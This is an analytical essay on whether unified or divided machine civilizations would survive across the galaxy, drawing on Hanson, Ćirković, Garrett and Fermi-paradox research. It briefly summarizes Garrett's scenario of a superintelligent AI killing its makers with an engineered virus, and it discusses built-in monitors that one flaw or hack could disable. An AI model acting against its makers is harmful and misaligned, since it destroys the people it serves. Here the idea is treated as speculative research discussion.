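A stagnant singleton could collapse if it met a danger it had forgotten how to handle. Hanson notes that armies often fight badly after a long peace, and nobody may notice the decline until a war begins. Suppose a singleton faces a major emergency every ten million years, or 100 in a billion years. If it has a 1 in 10 chance of failing each time, its chance of surviving all 100 is about 1 in 38,000. To have an even chance of surviving them all, it would need a failure risk of no more than about 1 in 145 per emergency.

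A singleton could save copies of the minds that handled its last emergency and restart them for the next, which an army cannot do with its veterans. It could also practise on simulated disasters. But the saved minds would have to understand the singleton's current machines, and after ten million years of changes they might not. This would be easier if the singleton had stopped changing, so stagnation could help it deal with familiar dangers even though it left it unprepared for new ones.

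A singleton might also last while the civilization inside it dwindled. In the Overcoming Bias post *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson imagines a competent world government that aims to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might prevent any rival from arising even as its population shrank towards extinction. Machines could reverse such a decline by making more copies of themselves, but a singleton would have them do so only if this served its goal. Otherwise it might keep just a few minds running at a few sites, where a single disaster could destroy them all.

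## How distance and the number of decision centres change the risk

A civilization can protect itself from local disasters by keeping minds at many sites. Over billions of years those sites would have to be around different stars, because stars eventually die. But distance limits how closely any government can control them. A message takes just over four years to travel from the Sun to the nearest star, and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. A colony 1,000 light years from its capital would wait 2,000 years for an answer to a question.

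Putting down a revolt would take even longer. If that colony rebelled, the capital would hear about it 1,000 years later, and a fleet travelling at half the speed of light would need another 2,000 years to get there. In general, a fleet based *d* light years away that travels at a fraction *v* of the speed of light arrives *d*(1 + 1/*v*) years after the trouble starts. To stop a dangerous project that takes 30 years to build, a fleet this fast would have to be based within 10 light years, even if the project were visible from its first day.

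A singleton could limit communication delays by staying small. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a civilization seeking only to outlive the Earth could settle a few neighbouring star systems, a few light years apart. A larger singleton would have to govern colonies it could not command in real time.

### Copies that agree without talking

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a civilization could stay unified across great distances if every expedition carries the same perfectly preserved goals. Colonies that met after a long separation might have developed different methods, but they could settle their differences with rules written before they parted. For example, a rule might give every unclaimed star to the nearest colony, so that two colonies that had never exchanged a message would still agree about who owned a given star.

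Each colony in such a galaxy acts without asking permission, so the galaxy has many decision centres. It could still be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because he counts a set of shared values as an agency. Copies of one mind might also coordinate by predicting each other, with each copy asking what it would do in the others' place. But each copy would need to know the others' circumstances, and its latest news of them might be 50,000 years old.

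New situations are harder to handle because the central interpreter that Forethought's report favours works only where communication is fast enough, so distant colonies would have to interpret their goals separately. If each of a million colonies had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of permanently adopting a different goal, one would do so every 1,000 years on average. The singleton could survive if loyal neighbours could contain each colony that changed its goal, but not if one such colony could destroy the rest.

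### Why distance may produce independent powers

The opposing view is that distant colonies will end up governing themselves. In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, Haqq-Misra (2023) applies existing law and politics to missions to other stars and concludes that communication delays may make some local autonomy unavoidable. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states keep jurisdiction over what they launch, must continually supervise private missions, and may visit each other's bases to inspect them. Supervision between stars would come years late, and sending inspectors might be impractical.

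Haqq-Misra also expects states to resist any new authority above them. The United States and several other countries have stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention, partly because it gives an international body power over the use of the deep seabed. He calls such precedents a working hypothesis, since future politics could be very different.

This is good evidence that a distant colony would need to make many of its own decisions, but weaker evidence that it would become a rival. A ship's captain out of radio contact can make decisions alone and stay loyal to their country. Haqq-Misra's political examples also concern states that resist losing power they already have. A singleton that chose its colonists' goals before launch would face this resistance only if those goals later changed.

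Colonies might change through drift, or because competition at the frontier favoured those that abandoned whatever slowed them down. Some settlers might also leave without permission, and one undetected departure could create a rival. According to Forethought's report, this danger would probably end once the singleton had claimed everything within reach.

### Disasters that one colony could start

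More colonies give a civilization more backups against local disasters, but some writers on existential risk argue that they also create more places where a galaxy-wide disaster could start. A swarm of self-replicating weapons or a change in the state of empty space, for example, might spread through the whole galaxy. Only one colony would have to start such a disaster, whether by accident, in a war, or deliberately, perhaps to end what it saw as unbearable suffering across the galaxy.

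Suppose each independent star system has a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of starting a catastrophe that would end the whole civilization. A single system would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting one in a billion years. But 100 million such systems would together start one every million years on average, and their chance of getting through a billion years without one would be e^(−1000), or effectively zero.

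The risk depends more on the number of independently governed systems than on the number of minds. A well-governed system can restrain its most reckless inhabitants, so doubling its population doesn't necessarily double the risk. But in a galaxy with no common authority, nobody may be able to restrain the most reckless system.

Similar minds make a common-cause failure more likely, but they can be an advantage when one colony's mistake could kill everyone. Suppose 1,000 colonies each consider an experiment that would destroy the galaxy, and each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99 percent. If they all reason identically from the same evidence, the chance is 1 percent. Independent errors are safer, however, when the civilization needs only one colony to get the answer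 right.

But shared goals would not be enough, because even loyal colonies can have accidents. If a billion of them ran the same dangerous machine, a fault in any one could be fatal. A singleton could limit the machine to one colony and share its results with the others. Independent powers that kept their discoveries secret would each have to take the risk.

Some risks don't grow with repetition. An experiment might be always fatal or always harmless, depending on unknown laws of physics. If the chance that it is fatal is one in a million, performing it a thousand times carries the same total risk as performing it once. The argument that more colonies mean more danger applies to local mistakes and bad intentions, which can differ between colonies.

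### Enforcers, shared norms and built-in oversight

If these disasters need enormous amounts of energy, a civilization could limit how much energy each power controls and have a much stronger enforcer uphold the limit. The enforcer would also have to stop powers from combining their resources, which might mean watching their communications. Proponents worry that the enforcer could become corrupt or cause a disaster itself. Because of light delay, an enforcer with all its forces in one place would also arrive far too late, so it would need forces near every star it policed.

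Independent powers could instead agree to act together against anyone who exceeded the limit. Each would have a reason to help, since a neighbour that grew too powerful would threaten its independence and survival. But if a few powers rejected the limit and secretly joined forces, they could still destroy everyone. With billions of powers, this would probably happen eventually.

The founders of each colony could also build oversight into its machinery. Local monitors would scan for a few forbidden projects, delete all other data they collected, and raise the alarm if they found one. They would need to be able to stop a project themselves, because the nearest help might be years away. This is the most promising of these proposals for a large galaxy, since distance doesn't slow a monitor that is already there. But if every colony used the same monitor, one flaw or one successful hack could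 disable them all.

A civilization could also settle more stars without adding decision centres able to destroy it. Some sites might only collect energy. Others might have only simple technology, or house minds in virtual worlds from which they could not affect anything outside. The machines running those virtual worlds would still need a trustworthy government.

Critics of the argument for galaxy-wide doom reply that a civilization would probably build superintelligent AI before it settled many stars, so it would have time to plan and could send AI monitors with every ship. This is a good reason to doubt that settling space must end in disaster. But it also supports some kind of unity, because somebody would have to make sure that every ship carried a monitor. It offers much less hope to a civilization already scattered under many governments.

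### Which of these disasters are possible

Self-replicating machines break no known law of physics, but they probably could not destroy a galaxy that was prepared for them. Warnings travel at the speed of light, so they would arrive before any swarm of these machines. If a swarm set out from 1,000 light years away at a tenth of the speed of light, a colony could have 9,000 years to prepare after the first warning arrived. At 99 percent of the speed of light, it would have only about ten years.

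Most of the other candidates depend on speculative physics. Strange matter is a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Faster-than-light travel might let an attacker arrive without warning, but nobody knows whether it is possible. Nobody knows whether the constants of nature can be changed, either.

The most discussed example is vacuum decay, in which empty space would fall into a state of lower energy. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* attributes it to a change in the Higgs field, part of the physics that gives particles their mass. Most disasters leave gas and dust that could form new stars and planets, but vacuum decay would not. The article calls it "wildly unlikely". Natural vacuum decay would favour neither unity nor division, but if someone could trigger it, the number of powers able to do so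 would matter.

*Vacuum Decay* reports a survey of 20 physicists, most of whom had published on the subject. Their average estimate was a 46 percent chance that our vacuum is only metastable, so that it could in principle decay. Their answers varied widely, with seven at 10 percent or less, seven at 70 percent or more, and six at 50 percent. Some of those six chose 50 percent because they thought no real prediction was possible.

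The survey's next question was how likely it is that any technology, however advanced, could reliably trigger the decay if the vacuum is metastable. The average answer was 19 percent, but 11 of the 20 physicists said zero. Some of them reasoned that the early universe, or natural events since then, would already have triggered it. Five answered 90 percent or more, arguing that a sufficiently determined civilization could do anything that physics allows. That argument goes too far, because physics allows some things that nobody could build. One example is a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, since the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of matter.

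Physicists who thought decay was possible generally expected it to be very difficult to trigger, even with the resources of a galaxy. If they are right, an ordinary colony could not do it alone. Very few powers might then be able to destroy everyone, however many colonies there were.

Whether anyone could start a galaxy-wide disaster depends on physics, which is the same for every colony. If there is a 50% chance that physics rules out such a disaster, then even a billion independent powers have at least a 50% chance of never suffering one, however long they last. The argument that such a disaster is nearly certain holds only if at least one kind is possible and its risk never falls to zero.

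If a colony triggered vacuum decay, the others could not escape by flying apart. Two ships leaving the same place in opposite directions at 70 percent of the speed of light would separate, as measured from either ship, at about 94 percent of the speed of light, so something travelling at the speed of light could still get from one to the other. The expansion of the universe will eventually put some colonies out of reach, but Forethought's report cites an estimate that it will take about 150 billion years until only a few dozen nearby galaxies are still reachable.

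### How many settlements are safest?

A simple model from this debate compares the benefit of backup settlements with the danger of extra decision centres. In each century, every settlement has a 10 percent chance of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all settlements. These chances are independent, and survivors can rebuild any settlement that fails. The civilization therefore ends only if all *N* settlements fail separately in the same century or if one destroys them all.

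For *N* settlements, the total risk per century is roughly 0.1^*N* + *N*/1,000,000. This approximation fails when *N* is very large. At a million settlements it gives a risk of 100 percent, while the exact formula, 1 − (1 − 0.1^*N*)(1 − 0.000001)^*N*, gives 63 percent.

| Independent settlements | Chance per century that everyone dies | Average survival time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 years |
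| 2 | 1% | 10,000 years |
| 6 | 7 in a million | 14 million years |
| 10 | 10 in a million | 10 million years |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 160 years |

Six settlements are safest, because a seventh would add a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone but reduce the chance that all of them fail separately by only 0.9 in a million.

If the danger each settlement poses to the others is one in a million per century, the safest number of settlements is six, but even six would have practically no chance of lasting a billion years. Reducing that danger would help far more than choosing the best number of settlements. If it fell to one in a trillion per century, the safest number would only double to 12, but as many as 69,000 settlements would have an even chance of lasting that long.

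### When unity would be safer

The original model doesn't include a singleton, but we can add one as an illustration. Suppose unity reduces the number of sources of galaxy-wide risk from *N* to one, because a single authority decides which dangerous projects may go ahead. Unity also creates a new risk *c* per century that a shared failure, such as a fatal order or a flaw in every monitor, destroys all the settlements. The two arrangements then compare as follows:

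Divided: 0.1^*N* + *N*/1,000,000

United: 0.1^*N* + 1/1,000,000 + *c*

Unity is safer if *c*, the shared-failure risk per century, is less than about (*N* − 1)/1,000,000, where *N* is the number of settlements. This threshold is 5 in a million for six settlements and almost 0.1 percent for a thousand. For a million, the exact formula gives a threshold of 63 percent, because that many independent settlements would be so dangerous.

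A singleton could easily pass this test and still fall far short of a billion years. Suppose it had a thousand settlements and a shared-failure risk of 0.05 percent per century. It would survive for about 200,000 years on average, twice as long as the divided civilization. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, its total risk would have to be below about 7 in 100 million per century, and the one remaining source of galaxy-wide risk alone would exceed that.

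The comparison also depends heavily on whether one settlement can destroy the others. If none can, unity adds the risk *c* without removing any, and the divided civilization is safer in this model, which leaves out war. Shared failures have happened many times on a smaller scale, but nobody knows whether most of the galaxy-wide disasters are possible. This argument for unity is therefore weaker than the figures for a million settlements suggest.

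An intermediate number of governments could carry less risk than either extreme. Suppose *c* is 1 percent. A thousand settlements under one government would have about a 1 percent risk of extinction per century, and a thousand independent ones would have a 0.1 percent risk. If the settlements were instead grouped under three governments, each would have a 1 percent chance of a shared failure that destroys only its own settlements. The chance of all three failing in the same century would be one in a million, and the three sources of galaxy-wide risk would add 3 in a million, for a total of 4 in a million.

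Those three governments would have to avoid destroying each other, and their failures would have to be independent. If they had even a 0.1 percent chance per century of a war that killed everyone, they would lose their advantage over a thousand peaceful independent settlements. A flaw all three had inherited from a common ancestor could have the same effect.

### Does space favour defence?

The model assumes that survivors rebuild lost settlements quickly, but a colony thousands of light years away could not replace a lost neighbour within a century. If rebuilding took a thousand years on average, each settlement would be empty about half the time, and the civilization would need far more than six settlements. The model also assumes that settlements never attack each other. How reasonable this is depends on whether defending is easier than attacking in space.

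*Space settlement and the time of perils*, an essay on whether settling space would make humanity safer, argues that distance would make war difficult and probably pointless. It compares distant planets to Europe and the Americas before regular contact, and notes that countries such as Bolivia and Bhutan have little to fight about because they barely interact. Daniel Deudney, whose warnings the essay discusses, compares a settled solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". But settlements around different stars would be much farther apart, since the nearest star is about 9,000 times as far from the Sun as Neptune is.

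Phil Torres has also warned that space settlements might fight, and that the distances between them would prevent any federation from keeping the peace. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this "Hobbesian" picture largely flawed. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a common ruler would live in constant fear of attack. The reply accepts, however, that any strategy for space should consider the risk of enormous suffering.

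Distance makes it hard to aim a weapon. An attacker four light years away sees a target as it was four years ago, and a laser beam takes another four years to arrive. If the target unpredictably changes its speed by one metre per second soon after the light leaves it, it will be about 250,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected when the beam arrives. One reply to the *Space settlement* essay cites an estimate that lasers are effective against a target that can react only if it is within about one light-second, which is less than the distance to the Moon. Defenders could also use mirrors, or spread their machines out so that no single hit would do much damage.

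A planet can't dodge like this, because its orbit is predictable far in advance. A one-tonne object moving at 90 percent of the speed of light would hit with the energy of about 28,000 megatons of TNT. If it came from ten light years away, the defenders would see the launch about 13 months before impact. Machines could reduce this danger by living in many small, movable habitats instead of on planets.

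Some writers expect attackers to win eventually, because destroying something is usually easier than building it. People take centuries to build a country, and nuclear weapons could ruin it in an hour. *Space settlement* counters that most scholars who find the idea of a balance between attack and defence useful think it tends to favour the defender. Their evidence comes from wars on Earth, where attackers usually want to capture territory. An attacker that only wanted to destroy everything would have an easier task.

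Distance would also let some colonies hide. The essay suggests that a few groups would cut off all contact to protect themselves from hostile AI and dangerous ideas, which can spread by radio only if somebody receives the signal. Critics answer that an AI determined to kill everyone could send a probe, which would be easier than sending colonists. Isolation could also endanger everyone else, because a colony that refuses all messages and visitors could build something terrible without its neighbours noticing.

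Strong defences would create a similar problem for a singleton, because they would protect a rebel from it as well as protecting its loyal colonies from the rebel. If rebels couldn't harm anyone else, the singleton could tolerate them, and the galaxy would gradually become multipolar without a war. But no fortification would stop vacuum decay, so the singleton could not tolerate a rebel able to trigger it. If such disasters are possible, a singleton would have to build its controls into each colony before launch, because it might never be able to impose them afterwards.

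## Which machine civilizations would survive to be seen

If one kind of machine civilization, singleton or multipolar, lasts longer than the other, most very old ones will be of that kind, even if it was rare at first. We could then infer what sort of alien civilization still exists, but only if we knew which kind lasts longer. We still wouldn't know whether we could see it.

### How a rare kind could come to dominate

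Suppose a million machine civilizations arise at about the same time, and each ends only when all its minds die. One percent are singletons, which end at a rate of 1 in 10 billion per year. The rest are multipolar societies, which end at a rate of 1 in 10 million per year.

After 100 million years, 99 percent of the singletons remain (e^(−0.01)), but only about 1 in 22,000 of the multipolar societies (e^(−10)).

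| Time since they arose | Singletons left | Multipolar societies left | Singletons' share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |
| 10 million years | 9,990 | 364,000 | 2.7% |
| 46 million years | 9,950 | 9,950 | 50% |
| 100 million years | 9,900 | 45 | 99.5% |

Swapping the two rates reverses the result. After 100 million years there would be about 980,000 multipolar societies, and only about one survivor in two million would be a singleton. Even lowering just the rate at which multipolar societies end, from 1 in 10 million per year to 1 in 100 million, would reduce singletons to 2.6 percent of the survivors. Nobody knows either rate to within a factor of ten, so the calculation can't show that old civilizations are singletons. It also ignores mergers and break-ups, which turn one kind into the other.

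Real civilizations would differ in age. If they had arisen steadily over the past five billion years, with the original rates and the same 1 percent share of singletons, about 80 percent of those alive today would be singletons. The other 20 percent would mostly be multipolar societies too young to have died out.

Long-lived civilizations make up a larger share of those alive at any moment than of all those that ever arise. *Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) compares this effect to an old forest, where trees that live more than a thousand years might be 1 percent of all the trees that ever grow but 10 percent of those standing today. If every civilization has the same chance of ending each year, whatever its age, those alive at any moment have total lifetimes twice as long, on average, as those of all civilizations that ever arise. The paper acknowledges that this chance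 may not stay constant, because an old civilization may have learned how to survive, or its technology may have given it new ways to destroy itself.

The rarer kind of survivor may be easier to find. Suppose each singleton in the table stays at one star and each multipolar society spreads to a million. After 100 million years, the singletons would occupy 9,900 stars and the multipolar societies 45 million. An astronomer who searched stars at random would almost always find a multipolar society first, even though there would be far more singletons.

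### A world government that lets nobody leave

Hanson coined the term Great Filter for whatever makes it rare for dead matter to become a civilization visible across space. His essay *Our Likely Future Filter* argues that the filter must be enormous, because the universe contains about 10^24 planets, yet we see only dead matter. He guesses that a substantial part of the filter lies ahead of us, and that the main danger is a stable world government that restricts what people can do.

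His argument starts from present trends. The world's cultures are merging, and states have become more capable and more centralized. He expects this to lead to a nearly totalitarian world government that is good at suppressing dissent, even if human-level AIs come to dominate society. He describes four possible endpoints:

- Fairly free expeditions settle other stars, and their varied descendants restart healthy cultural competition. Some of them might later return to fight for control of Earth.
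- A catastrophe leaves Earth without a civilization for the half billion years in which it can still support advanced life. Hanson thinks this is hard to achieve, and that even a full-scale nuclear war today would not do it.
- Expeditions leave, but Earth's government controls them so tightly and permanently that they never become rivals. He considers this very unlikely.
- An entrenched and effectively immortal government stops anyone from leaving.

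Hanson thinks most of the remaining filter comes from the fourth endpoint, a singleton that survives but that nobody can see from far away.

This seems to conflict with his view that governments without rivals tend to decay. He answers that once there was nothing left to invent, a government would no longer need to be flexible and would only have to keep control. Earlier world governments might decay and collapse, but he expects the civilizations that replaced them to follow the same trends.

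One reader objected that Hanson treats two possible outcomes inconsistently. Hanson thinks a permanent catastrophe is unlikely because life would have half a billion years to recover, but a government that bans colonization would have to keep control for just as long. It would have at least an even chance of doing so only if its risk of losing control were no more than about 1 in 720 million per year. A single lapse might be enough to end the ban, because nobody could recall colonists who had already spread to many stars.

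Even a strong tendency towards permanent government might leave too many exceptions. Suppose civilizations rise and fall on each planet until one either sends out free colonists or becomes a permanent government, and that permanent government is ten times as likely. About one planet in 11 would still send out free colonists.

A singleton's motives are also uncertain. It might ban independent colonies because it feared them, or it might claim every star within reach because it feared aliens or wanted to leave no room for a rival.

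### City-states and empires

An advanced civilization might also stay at home because it did not want to leave. In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) contrasts two models. An "empire-state" spreads from star to star and uses ever more resources. A "city-state" stays in its home system, perhaps with a few neighbouring ones, and tries to make better use of what it has. He thinks advanced civilizations are more likely to resemble city-states.

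His main argument, which he made with Bradbury, is that machines would lose the drive to expand that natural selection gave to living things. Expansion would also slow communication and make computing less efficient. Even the death of its star might not force a civilization to move. Nuclear fusion turns less than 1 percent of a star's mass into energy, and he estimates that the gravity of the dead star left behind could supply at least ten times as much energy.

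The argument about motives is weaker for a multipolar society, where one faction that wants to expand may be enough to start a race for the frontier. Ćirković thinks civilizations would foresee the waste of such a race and choose a different path early, but rivals can foresee the waste and still be unable to prevent the race. He also mentions that efficient neighbours might contain a would-be empire, but they would have to notice it in time and act together.

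His distinction is about expansion and not about the number of decision centres, so each of his models could have either form of government:

| | Stays compact | Expands |
|---|---|---|
| One highest authority | A government that bans colonization | A singleton whose colonies all keep the same goal |
| Several independent powers | Factions that share the energy of one star | Colonies that race each other to new stars |

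Evidence that old civilizations are compact would therefore not show that they are singletons.

Ćirković connects expansion with tyranny. He suggests that an advanced civilization would be safe from most natural disasters, and that totalitarianism may be its most persistent remaining danger. An empire would be somewhat more exposed to it, because a ruler could turn the large forces needed for conquest against the empire's own citizens. Totalitarian states might also avoid contact with outsiders, which could partly explain why we have not detected other civilizations. But a totalitarian city-state could be very durable, so the argument is more about how well a civilization's inhabitants would live than about how long they would survive.

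### Would an efficient civilization be invisible?

Ćirković compares a wasteful civilization to a city whose badly designed street lamps light up the sky. An efficient civilization would let very little light or radio escape, so we are more likely to detect a wasteful one.

Getting more computing from each unit of energy can hide a civilization's stray signals better than its heat, because nearly all the energy it uses eventually becomes waste heat. A swarm of collectors that absorbs a quarter of a star's light, and neither stores the energy nor beams it away, must release the same amount of power as infrared radiation. To be nearly invisible, a civilization would have to use little energy or release its heat at a very low temperature.

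Astronomers have looked for this heat. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026), Curtis, Rowland and colleagues modelled the stars, dust and central black holes of 129 nearby galaxies and found no galaxy that gave off more infrared light than these could explain. Tests with artificial signals added to the data showed that, in galaxies with little star formation, their method could detect swarms capturing as little as 4 or 5 percent of the starlight. The team concluded with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies contain swarms capturing a quarter of their light.

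That limit still allows one such galaxy in every 40. An earlier search by Brian Lacki, which Curtis and colleagues describe, covered about three million galaxies and found none that a civilization had completely enclosed and cooled almost to the temperature of empty space. But it could not detect a civilization that used only part of its galaxy. These searches are strong evidence against the most extreme empires but provide almost no evidence about city-states, because a civilization that captured all the light of one Sun-like star would change its galaxy's output by less than one part in a billion.

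City-states would be easier to find in our own galaxy. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) describes a search of 5 million sources within about 1,000 light years, which produced seven Dyson sphere candidates. All were small red stars with more infrared light than expected. But *Project Hephaistos* (2026) reports that the James Webb Space Telescope has since shown bright galaxies almost directly behind at least two of them. For two others, *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) reports that the infrared light seems to come from a point slightly to one side of the star. None of the candidates is good evidence of a civilization.

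### Does AI kill civilizations young?

Perhaps there are few old civilizations to find. Garrett (2024) suggests in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that technical civilizations typically last less than 200 years because AI destroys them before they can settle other planets. AI might surpass its makers within decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take many decades or centuries. Almost every civilization would therefore face the dangers of AI while all its members still lived on one planet.

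Garrett expects competing groups to turn AI into weapons before it becomes superintelligent. The rapid decisions of these weapons could escalate a conflict further than anyone intended, possibly into a nuclear war that destroyed both the biological civilization and its machines. He also describes a danger that doesn't depend on rivalry, in which a superintelligent AI kills its makers, for example with an engineered virus.

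An AI that killed its makers would explain the absence of biological civilizations but not of machine ones. Garrett says that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to spread through the galaxy. His filter can explain a galaxy without machines only if the machines nearly always die too, and the main cause he gives is war between rivals.

He supports this part of the argument with other writers' warnings about automated weapons. He doesn't model how often rivals would go to war or how often a war would kill everyone. Bargaining theory gives good reasons to expect some machine factions to fight, but no reason to expect almost all of them to destroy themselves within two centuries.

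Garrett's calculation doesn't fill this gap. It puts the number of communicating civilizations in our galaxy at *N* ≈ 0.01*L*, where *L* is how many years each one lasts. The 0.01 is the rate of suitable planets, about one every ten years, multiplied by a one-in-ten chance that a technical civilization develops on each. A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilizations at a time, which fits the failure to find any.

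But the one-in-ten chance is an optimistic guess, and Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If the chance were one in a hundred million, the galaxy would contain only about one civilization at a time even if each lasted a billion years. So silence implies short lifespans only if civilizations arise often. In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) calculate that if intelligent life is common, the lack of contact limits the lifespan of technological civilizations to about 5,000 years. They stress that this is an upper bound, not a prediction.

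In *Blink and you'll miss it*, published a year later, Garrett used almost the same equation to reach a very different conclusion. He replaced a civilization's lifetime with the time during which we could recognize its technology. Suppose we can detect a technology from the point where it first becomes visible until it is a million times more advanced. If it doubles in capability every five years, it passes through this range in about 100 years. We would then expect to see only about one civilization at a time, even if they all survived for eons. Garrett acknowledges that large energy-collecting structures could remain visible for millions of years, which makes the argument less convincing for waste heat.

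### What silence can show

Silence therefore fits quiet singletons, factions that destroyed themselves, and a galaxy where nobody else ever arose. Suppose we initially give each of these explanations a 20 percent chance and civilizations that spread visibly a 40 percent chance. If the sky would certainly be silent under the first three explanations, but would have only a 1 percent chance of being silent if visible civilizations existed, then observing silence lowers the chance of visible civilizations to less than 1 percent and raises each of the others to about 33 percent.

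Ćirković is therefore right that the absence of empires gives "weak probabilistic support" to the city-state model, but it supports extinction and empty space equally. The probability of each explanation also depends on its starting odds. *Framing the Possibility Space for Technosignature Searches* (2026) observes that researchers reveal their own starting odds when they choose where and how to search.

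Explanations in which many civilizations arise must also account for why almost all of them end up invisible. Suppose our galaxy has produced 1,000 civilizations, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of staying quiet or dying before it becomes visible. The chance that none becomes visible is about 1 in 23,000. In his review *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković makes this objection to the claims that all civilizations destroy themselves or that all become totalitarian. Events on distant planets are unlikely to be coordinated, and some totalitarian states might expand aggressively. He prefers explanations with a shared cause, such as a huge burst of radiation that sterilizes many planets at once.

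Advanced minds might make the same choice without coordinating if they all discovered the same good reason for it. Civilizations also don't all have to die in the same way. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that the filter may just be the ordinary odds of survival in a universe with many dangers. If every civilization faced five separate dangers, and each danger killed 90 percent of the civilizations it struck, only 1 in 100,000 would survive.

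The absence of visible machine civilizations is a little easier to explain if such civilizations are unified. If a divided civilization has 100 independent powers, each with a 1 percent chance of expanding visibly, the chance that none of them does is only 37 percent. For a unified civilization with the same 1 percent chance, it is 99 percent. Seeing no civilizations is therefore stronger evidence against long-lived divided civilizations than against long-lived unified ones, provided that the members of a divided civilization could expand and nobody could stop them.

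Even so, quiet singletons would have to stay quiet almost without exception. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, distinguish "loud" civilizations, which expand and visibly change the space they occupy, from "quiet" ones. Assuming that loud civilizations grow out of quiet ones, Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect even one other quiet civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 quiet civilizations become loud. If world governments kept all but one planet in 11 from sending out colonists, the share becoming loud would still be far above that limit.

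Hanson and colleagues also argue that loud civilizations could exist even though we see none now. Such civilizations would prevent newcomers like us from arising in the space they hold, so any newcomer arises where none of them has yet reached. The researchers estimate that loud civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. These figures depend heavily on their model of how rarely advanced life arises.

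### What could tell the explanations apart

Even microbes elsewhere in the solar system would be valuable evidence. *The Rest is Silence* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that we can't yet distinguish an empty universe from one full of life we haven't found. If microbes on Mars or in Europa's ocean had an origin separate from ours, life would probably be common. That would make it harder to explain the silence by saying that life almost never begins, though intelligence might still be extremely rare. Microbes related to life on Earth would be much weaker evidence, because life could have travelled between planets on rocks.

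A galaxy full of waste heat would prove that not every civilization stays at home. The pattern of the heat might also be a clue to how its owners were governed. Ćirković expects competing colonists to leave a largely exhausted region behind a busy frontier, whereas a singleton might settle stars according to one plan. But independent powers could also agree on a plan, so the pattern would not be conclusive. A swarm around one very old star, with no sign of activity around neighbouring stars, would support either the city-state model or a ban on colonization. Abandoned machinery around many stars would be evidence of self-destruction, particularly if it showed damage from weapons.

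Small probes could reveal a civilization that expanded quietly. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, rejects the astronomer Sergey Popov's suggestion that rational AIs would see little point in spreading through the galaxy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light needs only about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, and could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years. Ivliev thinks at least some machine civilizations would send such probes to preserve knowledge and insure against disaster. Since we have found none, he concludes that probably no old, stable civilization with this ability ever arose within reach of us.

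Ivliev's argument doesn't require all civilizations to behave alike, because a single one willing to send probes would be enough to leave traces. But a probe this small could easily escape notice. *Fermi's Paradox* calls it "an act of faith" to assume that the solar system contains no alien objects, because we have searched so little of it. A careful search that found nothing would strengthen the argument.

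Detecting an alien signal soon may be difficult. *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species* (Grimaldi, 2026) considers the common suggestion that alien signals have already reached Earth and we missed them. We would have a high chance of detecting a signal from within a few hundred light years today only if we had missed an implausible number since searches began 65 years ago, perhaps more than there are habitable planets in that region.

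The first civilization we detect might also be unlike most others. Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, points out that astronomers often discover the brightest examples of something first, and that these are often rare and short-lived. A source 10,000 times brighter than normal is visible from 100 times as far away, so we can see it in a million times as much space. If every civilization were that bright for a millionth of its life, we would be about as likely to detect one during its bright phase as at any other time. That phase could be its last, as it might be in a global nuclear war, which Kipping notes is the brightest thing humanity could produce today. Even if nearly all old machine civilizations were quiet singletons, the first civilization we detected might be a multipolar one destroying itself.
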